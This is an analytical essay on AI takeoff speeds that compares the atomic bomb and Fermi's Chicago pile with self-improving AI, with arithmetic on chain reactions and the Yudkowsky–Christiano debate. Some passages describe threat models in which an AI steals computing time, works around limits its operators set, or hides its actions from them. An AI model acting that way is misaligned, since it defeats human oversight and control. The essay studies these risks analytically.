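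As the dispute over GPT-3 showed, a smooth curve for predicting text is weaker evidence about other skills. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a post by a believer in sudden jumps, goes further. It argues that near the level of genius, small changes in a system's settings, and perhaps in its compute, can bring large changes in intelligence, and that forecasts based on compute ignore the distance between Einstein and an average person. The comparison has some merit, because *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* estimates that the brains of dull and brilliant people differ by less than a factor of ten in compute. But it is an odd model for a gap, because people exist at every level between the average and Einstein, so intermediate brains evidently work.

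The remaining candidate for a sudden gain is a single invention, such as the transformer. Google researchers introduced this neural network design in 2017, and nearly all large language models are based on it. The first transformer translated between languages only somewhat better than its rivals. The systems that surprised the public came years later, after developers had made transformers much larger and trained them on far more text. A better invention might produce a larger immediate gain, but the gain would have to be very large to stand out in a field that moves this fast. By the same calculation as for the imagined trillion-dollar project, an invention as good as a hundredfold increase in compute would have been worth less than two years of progress.

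In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that Go programs were improving by about one amateur grade a year, and thought they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive. This happened about eight years early, partly because Google and Facebook had begun to invest heavily in the problem. AlphaGo's win is among the most striking surprises in the history of AI, but eight years is still short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum.

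Yudkowsky's side has a reply that doesn't depend on any of these candidates. A commenter presenting Yudkowsky's case granted that the first AGI systems will look pathetic beside later ones, as the first atomic bombs do beside later bombs, but argued that how much the first systems change the world is a separate matter. That depends on facts of computer science, just as the effect of the first bombs depended on facts of nuclear physics, and no law of nature makes all prototypes equally harmless. This is correct, and it rebuts anyone who argues only that first versions are usually feeble. But it doesn't establish what the facts of computer science are. Someone in 1930 could likewise have said correctly that the strength of an atomic bomb would depend on nuclear physics without knowing anything about how strong it would be.

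### What the Sun proved

People in 1930 did have one clue, the sun. Sammy Martin, a researcher on AI governance, built an argument about takeoff around it in *Uncontrollable Super-Powerful Explosives*, a dialogue between two researchers set in the late nineteenth century. The gradualist expects explosives to improve little by little, while the catastrophist expects somebody to discover a wholly new kind.

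In a sketch of the argument set in 1870, the gradualist says that explosives have already had their great leap, with black powder and dynamite. Many people are now making small improvements, so the gradualist thinks nothing qualitatively new is likely. The catastrophist points to the Sun, which warms the whole Earth, and predicts that people will one day learn to release the same energy. The gradualist suspects that the Sun is just a huge ball of gas heated by its own collapse. To copy it, people would have to gather as much gas as a star contains, and they would work up to that amount gradually.

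Here the catastrophist has a calculation to offer. The physicist Lord Kelvin had worked out that collapse could keep the Sun shining for only some millions of years, and the Earth seemed to be far older. So the Sun must have some other source of energy, immensely more powerful than any that people knew. The catastrophist can't say when anyone will tap it or exactly how strong it will be, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it turned out to be about as strong as dynamite. The gradualist accepts the logic and doubts Kelvin's calculation. (Kelvin trusted the calculation, and concluded that the geologists had the Earth's age wrong.)

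The jet car weakens the clever point about coincidence by showing how such a coincidence can arise without luck. If people adopt a new source of power as soon as it matches the old one, its first use will always be about as strong as what it replaces. Critical mass ruled this out for the bomb, but nobody in 1870 could have known that it would.

One reader objected that the Sun's power density is too low for anyone to have inferred from it that a huge burst of energy was possible. Averaged over its whole mass, the Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a resting human body gives off more than one. But power is a rate, and over a billion years the Sun's output adds up to about six million megajoules per kilogram, compared with 24 from burning coal. The Sun was therefore excellent evidence that matter contains an enormous store of energy, but not that anyone could release it quickly.

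It also didn't show people which reaction to use. The Sun runs on fusion, the joining of light nuclei. *Don't fear the strangelet*, an essay on whether physics permits runaway disasters, explains that fusion sustains itself under the crushing gravity of a star's core but not under ordinary conditions on Earth. The bombs of 1945 split heavy nuclei instead. The catastrophist would have correctly judged how much energy was available but expected it to come from the wrong reaction.

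In Martin's comparison, the human brain corresponds to the Sun, and present machine learning to ordinary explosives. The brain is proof that matter can be generally intelligent on about twenty watts, but not that AI must work the same way. According to The Transmitter (2025), the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano expects AI to keep succeeding even as it diverges from neuroscience, because the brain "holds no exclusive rights" on how to create intelligence. The brain's existence also doesn't settle whether the path to a generally intelligent machine contains a jump. Martin sees this as the important difference between the two cases, because the catastrophist had something close to a proof that the Sun was neither a larger version of a familiar fire nor a collapsing cloud, while nobody has a comparable proof that a human mind is more than a larger version of a chimpanzee's, or that larger versions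 of existing AI systems will fall short of it.

Some readers complained that the dialogue is unfair because everyone knows how the story of explosives ends. A nineteenth-century enthusiast could have argued just as confidently for personal jetpacks or routine travel to Mars. Martin answers that readers should ignore the ending and judge the arguments by what the two researchers knew. By that standard, the catastrophist's argument about the Sun holds up rather well, thanks to Kelvin, but people who expect a sudden jump in AI have nothing comparable to cite.

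### Factories and forecasts

The Manhattan Project was mostly construction, although contrasting discovery in physics with slow engineering can make the bomb sound like a laboratory result. The project cost about $1.9 billion to the end of 1945, equal to roughly 1 percent of US output in 1943. (Grace has the percentage about right but gives the sum as $19 billion.) *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* give the same breakdown by site. Oak Ridge, where the uranium enrichment plants stood, accounted for 63 percent of the total, Hanford, which made plutonium, for 21 percent, and Los Alamos, the laboratory famous for the bomb, for 4 percent.

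Nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's money seems to have gone on building and equipping the sites, and the rest on running them. Wellerstein suggests that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research, and explains Germany's failure in the same way. German physicists weren't very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to an industrial programme. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have built it.

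If money and factories produced the jump, then a surge of spending could produce one in AI without any gap in nature, which is a problem for the argument from physics. Grace noticed that explosives had improved slowly until the United States spent a fortune on them, and then improved very fast, yet the argument treats the spending as a side issue. Grace suggests that the physics may help to explain the spending. If toothpaste came only in large buckets, people would buy a bucket, though many would have preferred a small tube. Similarly, if nuclear weapons come only in powerful versions, a government that wants one has to pay for a powerful one. The war made the United States willing to pay still more to get it sooner. This explanation is speculative, as Grace says, but it fits the accounts fairly well.

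A narrower contrast with AI still holds. The engineers at Oak Ridge did not increase the energy in a kilogram of uranium. They might have failed or taken ten years longer, but whenever they succeeded, the result would have been far stronger than any chemical explosive. In AI, engineering determines how capable a model is as well as when it arrives, because its ability comes from the compute, data and design that developers put into it.

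Physicists could also work out the size of the result beforehand. When a uranium nucleus splits, the pieces together weigh about 0.09 percent less than the nucleus and the neutron that struck it. Einstein's equation E = mc² turns that missing mass into energy. For one kilogram of uranium:

0.0009 kg × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 8 × 10¹³ joules, or about 80 million megajoules

That is the figure in Grace's table, and it takes only a list of atomic masses to get it.

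In early 1940 Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, warned the British government in their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that a "super-bomb" could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. A typical bomb then weighed 500 pounds. They made this estimate although nobody had yet isolated a gram of uranium-235. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, calls the estimate very conservative, and the Fat Man bomb was about twenty times as powerful.

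Their estimate of how hard the bomb would be to make was much worse. Reed reports that their figure for the critical mass was too low by a factor of more than seventy, because they had overestimated how readily uranium-235 splits. The yield also remained uncertain until the Trinity test. Physicists at the site ran a betting pool beforehand, with bets from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the explosion was about 22,000. Still, a government learned from the memorandum, five years before the test, that one bomb could probably destroy the centre of a large city.

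The LessWrong commenter who objected to judging the bomb by its cost concludes from cases like this that people who want to predict technology should study physical limits, such as those set by the masses of atoms, instead of extrapolating from past progress. For computing, the commenter suggests the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This advice would have worked well in 1939, but it helps much less with AI, because the Landauer limit restricts how much computing a given amount of energy allows, not how much intelligence a given amount of computing can produce.

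Forecasters need that second quantity, but estimates of it are extremely loose. Davidson tried to estimate how much more effective compute it would take to go from an AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs to one that could do them all. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his answer as between one and nine orders of magnitude, most likely around four. The ends of that range differ by a factor of a hundred million, so the last stretch could take anywhere from months to many years. Yudkowsky has strong views about the nature of intelligence, but Richard Ngo, a researcher who has debated takeoff with him, describes the central ideas as pointers towards a precise theory that doesn't exist yet.

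Without such a theory, nobody can show that AI has no gap, so the argument's third premise has to be weakened to say that nobody has found one. Even then, the bomb is little help in estimating the chance of a sudden jump. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that general intelligence depends on an undiscovered core, and a 50 percent chance that finding it would cause a large jump. They should then put the chance of a jump by this route at 5 percent. Both estimates have to be based on evidence about minds and machines, which the energy in a uranium nucleus doesn't provide.

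## The chain reaction as a model of self-improving AI

Yudkowsky's best-known nuclear comparison is to Fermi's pile in Chicago. It has little to do with weapons and doesn't depend on a gap in energy. The pile's neutron count always levelled off until its multiplication factor, k, passed 1, after which the count kept growing until somebody stopped the reaction. Yudkowsky suggests that AI systems that improve AI systems may have a similar threshold.

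### Three versions of the comparison

The comparison goes back to Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks published in 2008. Physicists stacked the bricks slowly, but once the pile passed k = 1, the neutrons determined how fast the reaction grew. Yudkowsky infers that slow progress in AI research doesn't imply slow progress by an AI that improves itself. He also stresses that a small difference can be decisive. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, but if it leads to 1.0006, the process keeps growing. In Yudkowsky's view, people improve themselves only weakly, because learning helps them learn more but their brains are much as they were ten thousand years ago, whereas an AI could rework its equivalent of the brain.

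Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the comparison more exact by treating k as the "return on investment" for neutrons and asking what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He notes in a footnote that uranium atoms aren't intelligent and that he isn't arguing by analogy. He uses the pile as a simple process to start from, and recommends working out the returns directly instead of looking for similar events in history. Many readers have read the pile as a stronger argument than that, perhaps because he goes on to describe imaginary AIs as "critical" and "prompt critical".

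By 2025 the emphasis had moved to safety. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, retells the story of the pile to argue that Fermi's team avoided a disaster because it understood the reaction, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well.

None of these versions depends on the bomb's leap in explosive power, which Grace warns readers not to confuse with the pile's threshold. Older explosives also used chain reactions, though chemical ones, so the chain reaction can't explain why the bomb was so much stronger than TNT. The 6,800 years of progress in explosives are therefore no evidence that AI has a critical point. Showing that AI has no similar energy gap also doesn't answer the argument based on the pile.

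### On either side of 1

The mathematics is short. If a pile starts with N₀ neutrons and nothing else supplies any, then after n generations it has

N = N₀ × kⁿ

The table gives the number of neutrons for each one at the start.

| k | After 1,000 generations | After 10,000 generations | Generations needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.000045 | Never doubles |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Never doubles |
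| 1.0006 | 1.8 | 400 | 1,156 |
| 1.001 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 693 |

After 1,000 generations, the neutron counts in the piles with k = 0.999 and k = 1.001 differ by a factor of about seven. After 10,000 generations, they differ by a factor of nearly 500 million, although k differs by only 0.2 percent.

The growth rate per generation is close to k − 1, so it changes smoothly around k = 1, from slightly negative just below the threshold to zero at it and slightly positive just above. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, the declassified report on the pile, Fermi (1952) reports that with one of the control strips one centimetre past the critical position, the reaction took about four hours to grow by a factor of 2.7. Crossing the threshold does, however, completely change where the process ends up if nobody intervenes.

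A real pile below the threshold still contains neutrons, because some uranium atoms split spontaneously and keep supplying new ones. If each neutron leads to k new ones on average, the total settles at 1/(1 − k) times what the spontaneous fissions provide in a generation, which is ten times at k = 0.9, a hundred times at 0.99 and a thousand times at 0.999. Fermi's team tracked this growth with a strip of indium foil near the centre of their pile. The foil registered 42 counts a minute when the pile was 15 layers high, 470 at 36 layers, 4,400 at 51 and 12,400 at 54. The pile became critical at about the 56th layer. The readings rose about 300-fold over those 39 layers, and ever more steeply, although the analogy is often summarised as if little happens until critical mass. The neutron counts gave plenty of warning, which nobody could have got just by looking at the bricks.

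### Twenty-eight minutes in Chicago

On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team drew the last cadmium rod out of the pile in six-inch steps. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so each step raised k slightly, and the neutron level climbed and then settled. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the neutron level would keep climbing. According to Yudkowsky and the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, k was now 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings amount to 2¹⁴ ≈ 16,000-fold growth.

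Fermi's report gives the same k but a faster growth rate. With all the cadmium out, the reaction doubled about once a minute. Its "relaxation time", the time needed to grow by a factor of 2.7, was about two minutes, which corresponds to a doubling every 83 seconds. The retellings may have mistaken the relaxation time for the doubling time, or the rod may have been partly in the pile during the first run. If the faster rate had applied throughout, the correction would be large, since 28 doublings make a factor of about 270 million. At either rate, a tiny excess over 1 produced steady exponential growth. The automatic safety device ended the reaction while it was still very weak, at about half a watt.

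Growth this slow was possible only because of delayed neutrons. Most of the neutrons from a fission, the prompt ones, come out at once, but about 0.6 percent come later, when fragments of the split atom break down further. Counting only prompt neutrons, the pile had

k = 1.0006 × 0.994 ≈ 0.9946

so the prompt reaction kept dying away, and the pile had to wait for the late neutrons to make up the difference. A doubling takes 1,156 generations at k = 1.0006. Spread over one or two minutes, that is an average of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds per generation. If prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, by Yudkowsky's figure. Even with a full millisecond for each generation, doubling would take little more than a second, too fast for anyone working a rod by hand.

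Prompt criticality, when prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction, is only about 0.65 percent above ordinary criticality (k = 1). The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies emphasizes this narrow margin. A reactor must reach k = 1 to be useful, but slightly beyond that, in the supplement's words, "it explodes".

A pile that passes prompt criticality destroys itself, but it doesn't explode like an atomic bomb. Its fuel heats, melts or flies apart, k falls below 1 again, and the reaction stops after only a tiny part of the uranium has split. In one accident with a machine that brought pieces of enriched uranium together by remote control, the reaction ended when it damaged the machine and pushed the pieces apart. In a bomb, k is far above 1, perhaps 2.3, and 66 generations turn a single neutron into about 10²⁴, enough to split several hundred grams of uranium. At a prompt k of 1.0006,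 66 generations add only 4 percent. Crossing the narrow margin would therefore have wrecked the reactor, which would have been dangerous in the middle of Chicago, but it wouldn't have caused an explosion like the one at Hiroshima.

### What k would mean for AI

The analogous question for AI is how much further improvement each improvement yields. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the key condition the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Whether this is true depends on the returns to added intelligence, for which Yudkowsky describes three possibilities.

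If k is below 1, each round of self-improvement yields less than the one before, and the process dies out. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts work w into improving itself might gain only the logarithm of w. If w is a million units, the gain is about 13.8 units. Reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the next gain by only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit, so improvement stops. People could still build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it might not be worth the cost.

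If k is slightly above 1, growth continues much as it has in the world economy. Any one AI contributes little compared with billions of people, so AI speeds up growth gradually as it gets cheaper. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who has predicted that the economy could eventually double every one to twelve months.

Yudkowsky calls the explosive case prompt critical. An AI gets quick returns by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on other people's computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. The main evidence is the history of our own species. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to reach *Homo erectus*, which suggests that returns on improving brains did not fall off steeply. Human civilisation has since grown enormously, even though no one could use the gains to build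 a bigger or faster brain.

We can infer very little about speed from k without knowing how long a generation lasts. One reader of the paper noted that money in a bank might have a k of 1.02, well above the pile's, which would seem to make a savings account more explosive than a heap of uranium. But each generation takes a year for the account and a fraction of a second for the pile. A self-improving AI with k = 1.001 would need 693 generations to double its ability, which would take 58 years if each generation took a month and under 12 minutes if each took a second.

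AI is also harder to model than the pile for two reasons. Each step of AI self-improvement produces a better or worse improver, so k can change with every step, whereas the neutrons in a pile do not add bricks to it, and k stays where the operators set it unless heat changes the materials. And, as Yudkowsky notes, uranium bricks will not push a cadmium rod back out, but a capable AI with a goal may look for ways around whatever is limiting it.

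### The condition for an explosion

Economists who study feedback of this kind usually write an equation for growth instead of counting generations. If A is the capability of AI, a simple version is

dA/dt = c × Aᵖ

where the left side is how fast A is rising and c is a constant. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, with the same doubling time for ever. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, each takes less time, and on paper A becomes infinite on a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen. The infinity marks a date by which the equation must have stopped being true.

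Recent work at Forethought, a research group on the consequences of advanced AI, gives p a definite meaning. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have studied a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. As Ord explains, models of this kind start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × Lᴸᵃᵐᵇᵈᵃ × A¹⁻ᵇᵉᵗᵃ

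Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. Lambda is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers do less than twice as much. Beta measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AIs do all the research, the number of researchers is the number of chips times the efficiency of the software, or L = C × A. Substituting this gives

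p = 1 + lambda − beta

so progress accelerates if lambda is greater than beta. In words, the extra research labour that comes from better software must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. This condition is the nearest thing in the literature to k = 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and that lambda is 0.6. If beta is 0.4, the first thousandfold gain takes 5.8 years and the second only about 1.4. If beta is 0.8, the first takes 20 years and the second 81. The second doubling would take about 10 months in the first case and 14 in the second, a difference that would be hard to detect in the noise of real research. Even when beta is above the threshold, efficiency keeps rising, but more and more slowly, whereas a pile with k below 1 settles at a fixed level. "Fizzle" is therefore too strong a word for this case.

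The equation assumes that research depends only on thinking, which is its obvious weakness. AI researchers also run experiments, which need chips. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that cleverer software can't shorten, infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. Critics who stress limits on compute argue that a fixed stock of chips would hold back even a vast population of AIs doing research. The size of this effect depends on whether those AIs could design smaller or more informative experiments, which nobody has been able to test at that scale.

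Ord also objects that the equation treats feedback as continuous, while AI improves in rounds that each take time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term borrowed from fields that include nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, A can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. It could if the rounds kept getting shorter fast enough. Ord cites a model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, in which AIs design faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

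Real rounds of self-improvement seem unlikely to shrink like that. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, while designing a better method of training a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but the gains would probably soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the process, then continue at a faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. Growth without an explosion could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year.

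Rapid growth may not need a critical threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and its efficiency about tenfold. If both trends lasted until AI did as much research as people do, AI's research effort would continue to grow 25-fold a year. People would produce that growth by buying chips and improving algorithms, whether or not each improvement led to another. In a nuclear pile, the equivalent would be adding neutrons from an outside source. The estimate depends on trends that the paper expects to weaken. It allows for about a ten-million-fold further increase in effective training compute over a decade, or fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold a year when the paper was published.

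### Would mediocre self-improvement come first?

Christiano objects to the pile analogy because he expects AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. People can measure how well AI improves AI without human help, and he expects that ability to rise continuously, as other abilities do. So when AI takes over the work from people, it should be improving at about the pace they had reached. If it could go much faster, it would have taken over earlier.

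A reader of the debate offered an equation that makes the argument easy to check:

da/dt = h + s × a

Here a is the quality of AI, h is the progress people make each year, and s × a is the progress AI makes. Progress is linear at first, while h dominates, and becomes exponential later, when s × a dominates. AI overtakes people when s × a equals h, and at that moment total progress is twice the human pace. Christiano similarly guesses that people alone might double AI's efficiency about once a year, and that the doubling time might be six months when AI does most of the work. He thinks later doublings would come faster and faster. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much happens before that.

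Yudkowsky replied that simple models of self-improvement don't behave as Christiano claims. He wrote that "there is a very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. A mediocre self-improver will no doubt exist before a great one, but he thinks it might come only a month or an hour earlier. Likewise, the pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical. Humans took about ten thousand years to go from being poor self-improvers to barely being able to build AI, which is a very short time on an evolutionary scale.

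The arithmetic of k supports Christiano more than this reply suggests. The difference between 0.999 and 1.001 appears only after thousands of generations, and growth is slowest when k is just above 1. To go from negligible to overwhelming self-improvement in a month, an AI would need very short generations or a k that rose well past 1 almost as soon as it reached it. Yudkowsky expects short generations because software can change in hours, and a jump in k because a small change in design could bring a large gain in general ability, as he thinks happened with our ancestors. But the argument for a jump depends again on the core of generality, and fast software changes would still have to overcome the slow training runs and experiments in Ord's account. The pile isn't evidence for either short generations or a jump in k. It shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, which is consistent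 with Christiano's equation.

His argument about the takeover also has a gap, because it requires AI to pass through a stage at which it contributes about as much as people do. If one model contributed a hundredth of what people do and the next contributed a hundred times what they do, AI would skip that stage. Christiano thinks such a large step is unlikely. If developers keep testing their models on research tasks, they should be able to see which view is right before AI's contribution overtakes people's.

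### How far AI speeds up AI research now

AI already does some of the work of improving AI. Ord lists several examples from the past decade, which he calls minor examples of partial automation. AI systems have found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve existing ones. Leading AI companies increasingly talk about having each system do more of the work of building its successor.

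These examples don't show how much faster AI research as a whole has become, and the speed-up would be hard to infer from the pace of progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to keep progress steady. AI could be supplying much of that extra effort even if progress isn't accelerating.

Writing code is only part of AI research. If coding is a fifth of the work and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.2 times as fast. For the loop to run at machine speed, AI would also have to choose the experiments, interpret them and decide what to build next. As long as people do much of this, the length of a generation depends a good deal on how fast they work. A lab in that position doesn't seem to be past the equivalent of prompt criticality. It could still be near that threshold, because it could automate the remaining steps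 quickly once its models were good enough.

### What Fermi could calculate

Fermi was confident enough on the morning of 2 December to send everyone to lunch. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that he usually ate at noon and had no doubt that the pile would go critical when the rod came out further. His confidence came partly from theory, since his team understood the chain reaction, including the role of delayed neutrons.

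It also came from measuring the pile as it grew, which the retellings tend to omit. The team had planned a complete sphere inside a fabric tent, so that they could pump out the air if the pile fell short of criticality. The pile became critical before they had finished the sphere. Fermi reports that separate experiments on the materials had underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004, about half the margin between criticality and prompt criticality. A team that relied only on those figures and stacked bricks to the planned height could have gone past criticality without expecting to.

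The team kept safe by tracking a quantity that they knew would reach zero at the critical point. They calculated it by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius by the neutron reading at its centre. It fell from 390 at 15 layers to 25 at 51 and 9.5 at 54. A straight line through the last two values reaches zero just before layer 56. Well before then, the team put cadmium strips into the pile, and afterwards they removed the strips only once a day to check how close the pile was to critical.

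Nobody has such a quantity for AI. Researchers can plot benchmark scores, but no theory predicts the score at which self-improvement takes off. The shape of the curve also depends on the choice of scale. Ord cites chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Whether growth in the model ever becomes explosive depends on returns over the whole course of improvement, so measurements over a short stretch can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

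Yudkowsky accepted in 2013 that nobody could hope to predict the critical moment as Fermi did, but he hoped to settle the cruder question of whether adding more bricks would eventually lead to rapid growth. In an imagined dialogue in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, one character keeps stacking bricks because scientists can't agree where the threshold is, and the other answers that their disagreement is a reason to stop. That advice is sound if there is good reason to think a dangerous threshold exists. Physicists had such a reason because they had seen neutrons multiply, but the case for a threshold in AI rests on disputed estimates of returns. Not knowing where a threshold lies also isn't evidence that it is close.

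Good theory does not give complete protection either. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American physicists expected one kind of lithium in a hydrogen bomb to be inert. It reacted, and the explosion was about three times as powerful as they had predicted. According to the supplement, a comparable surprise in Fermi's pile could have left Chicago with an exclusion zone.

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Governments could then see whether the rounds of improvement were getting shorter, and by how much, while people were still doing part of the work, although they could not tell from the figures where an explosion begins.

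## A single-purpose device against a product with useful weaker versions

The Manhattan Project had no weapon until the summer of 1945. A bomb has one purpose, and half the uranium needed for a critical mass could not produce a nuclear explosion, so nobody would have paid for an early, inferior version. But AI developers can sell a system that translates badly or writes mediocre code, then use the income to build and sell a better one. Gradualists see this as a strong reason to expect AI to improve in visible steps.

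### Why weaker versions should come first

Christiano made this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. A worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so somebody usually builds the worse one first. An AI slightly less capable than an extremely powerful one would affect economic growth and military strength almost as much. The world should therefore be changing very fast before anyone builds the extremely powerful system.

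The essay also makes the point in terms of money. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the economy, and would have collected six months of enormous profits. Similarly, before anyone could buy a decisive strategic advantage (a military lead large enough to dictate terms to everyone else), a rival could have spent less on a smaller advantage and used it to seize the leader's assets.

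Christiano counts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the pattern of worse versions of a technology coming first. His own reasoning easily explains the exception, because nobody would have made money from a weak bomb. His argument about AI therefore depends on weaker AI being valuable and on investors noticing that it is, and Yudkowsky disputes both claims.

### The exchange about the Manhattan Project

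Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in an online chat in September 2021, joined by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. In the published log, Christiano says he expects AI to resemble early computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels "or basically anything else", while Yudkowsky expects it to be like nuclear weapons. Christiano guesses that Yudkowsky would instead say that history usually shows sudden change, and that smooth growth is a strange thing to extrapolate.

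Christiano then asked for an example of any technology besides nuclear weapons that had such a discontinuous impact. He said people had looked at every case they could find, and hardly anything resembled the AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky offered the Wright Flyer, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane. He also asked whether Christiano wanted to dismiss the bomb too, and listed possible grounds: it arguably hadn't changed the outcome of the war, large numbers of conventional weapons could have done most of what it did, and the Japanese had been bluffed into thinking that the Americans could drop one every week. He suggested that somebody could surely draw a graph on which the bomb looked like business as usual.

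Christiano thought the bomb was more sudden than almost any other technology, but much less sudden than what Yudkowsky expects of AI, and called it the outer limit of what looked plausible. It took years and tens of billions of dollars in today's money to develop. After a few more years and a few more tens of billions, it provided significantly, but not absurdly, more destruction or deterrence per dollar. He also thought it was no coincidence that the country that built it was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons.

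He corrected that last point almost at once. The United States made up only about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of total munitions spending. The correction helps Yudkowsky's argument, because a project that takes two percent of a budget can start without anybody treating it as the centre of the field. If the bomb had taken most of the arms budget of the richest country in the war, it would be a poor precedent for a surprise from a modest team. But the Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, so it doesn't show that a small group can do such a thing cheaply.

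Yudkowsky then said that he is far more worried about AI than about coal or nuclear weapons because he expects it to be different from them. Christiano found that reasonable but complained that Yudkowsky offered no short-term predictions that would reveal the difference. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends less on the bomb than Christiano's charge implies, since he uses it as an existence proof, for which one example is enough.

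### What a precursor is worth

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful inventions have precursors, and he is sure that after any fast takeoff people will be able to look back and identify the systems that foreshadowed it. But he denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. He writes in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that an almost critical pile existed in Chicago "one hour earlier" than the critical one. Physicists had also experimented with other nuclear systems, but these produced little net power. The Wright brothers had built prototypes, but none that flew just 80 percent slower than their successful plane.

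One of his reasons is that ability doesn't rise in proportion to the number of ideas. AlphaGo contained little that was new to AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. Another is that circumstances can have thresholds even where ability has none. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does from its operators has good reason to behave, but loses that reason once it can hide everything. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes many months. He adds that self-improvement may have a threshold like the nuclear pile's.

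He also gives examples to show that close precursors can achieve almost nothing. No company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and ended up with 10 percent of Amazon's value, and no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's technology but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

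The business examples seem weak because they compare a winner with its rivals, while Christiano's argument also covers the winner's own early versions. Amazon opened in 1995 as a bookshop. Bitcoin traded for less than a dollar until 2011, two years after its launch. The Wrights' longest flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds, they needed two more years to stay up for half an hour, and the US Army bought its first aeroplane in 1909. Christiano himself replies that the brothers had to make the Flyer much better before it was important. Anyone watching these inventions had years of warning. Of Yudkowsky's technological examples, only the bomb was enormously important the first time anyone used it.

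The chimpanzee example is harder to dismiss, and Christiano admits it is awkward for him. Like AI Impacts, he answers that evolution wasn't selecting for science. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets for years to set up a sales department, then sees sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight when it finally does. AI companies are unlikely to overlook such an obvious gain for long.

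Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He agrees that evolution differs from engineering, but says this doesn't show whether the difference makes sudden gains more or less likely, and that engineers could still come across whatever change set humans apart. He is right that this is possible, but he would need a further reason to think that engineers will find nothing valuable on the way. The sales of today's AI systems suggest that they have already found something valuable.

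### Innovation and industry

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky suggested that the real question was whether AGI is more like an innovation or more like a measure of a whole industry's performance. One team can build an innovation, and it may suddenly work. An industry's performance is the sum of thousands of improvements by many firms, so a surprise in one place barely changes the total. World output is the extreme case, because each stage of production depends on others and a huge improvement in one stage leaves the rest as bottlenecks.

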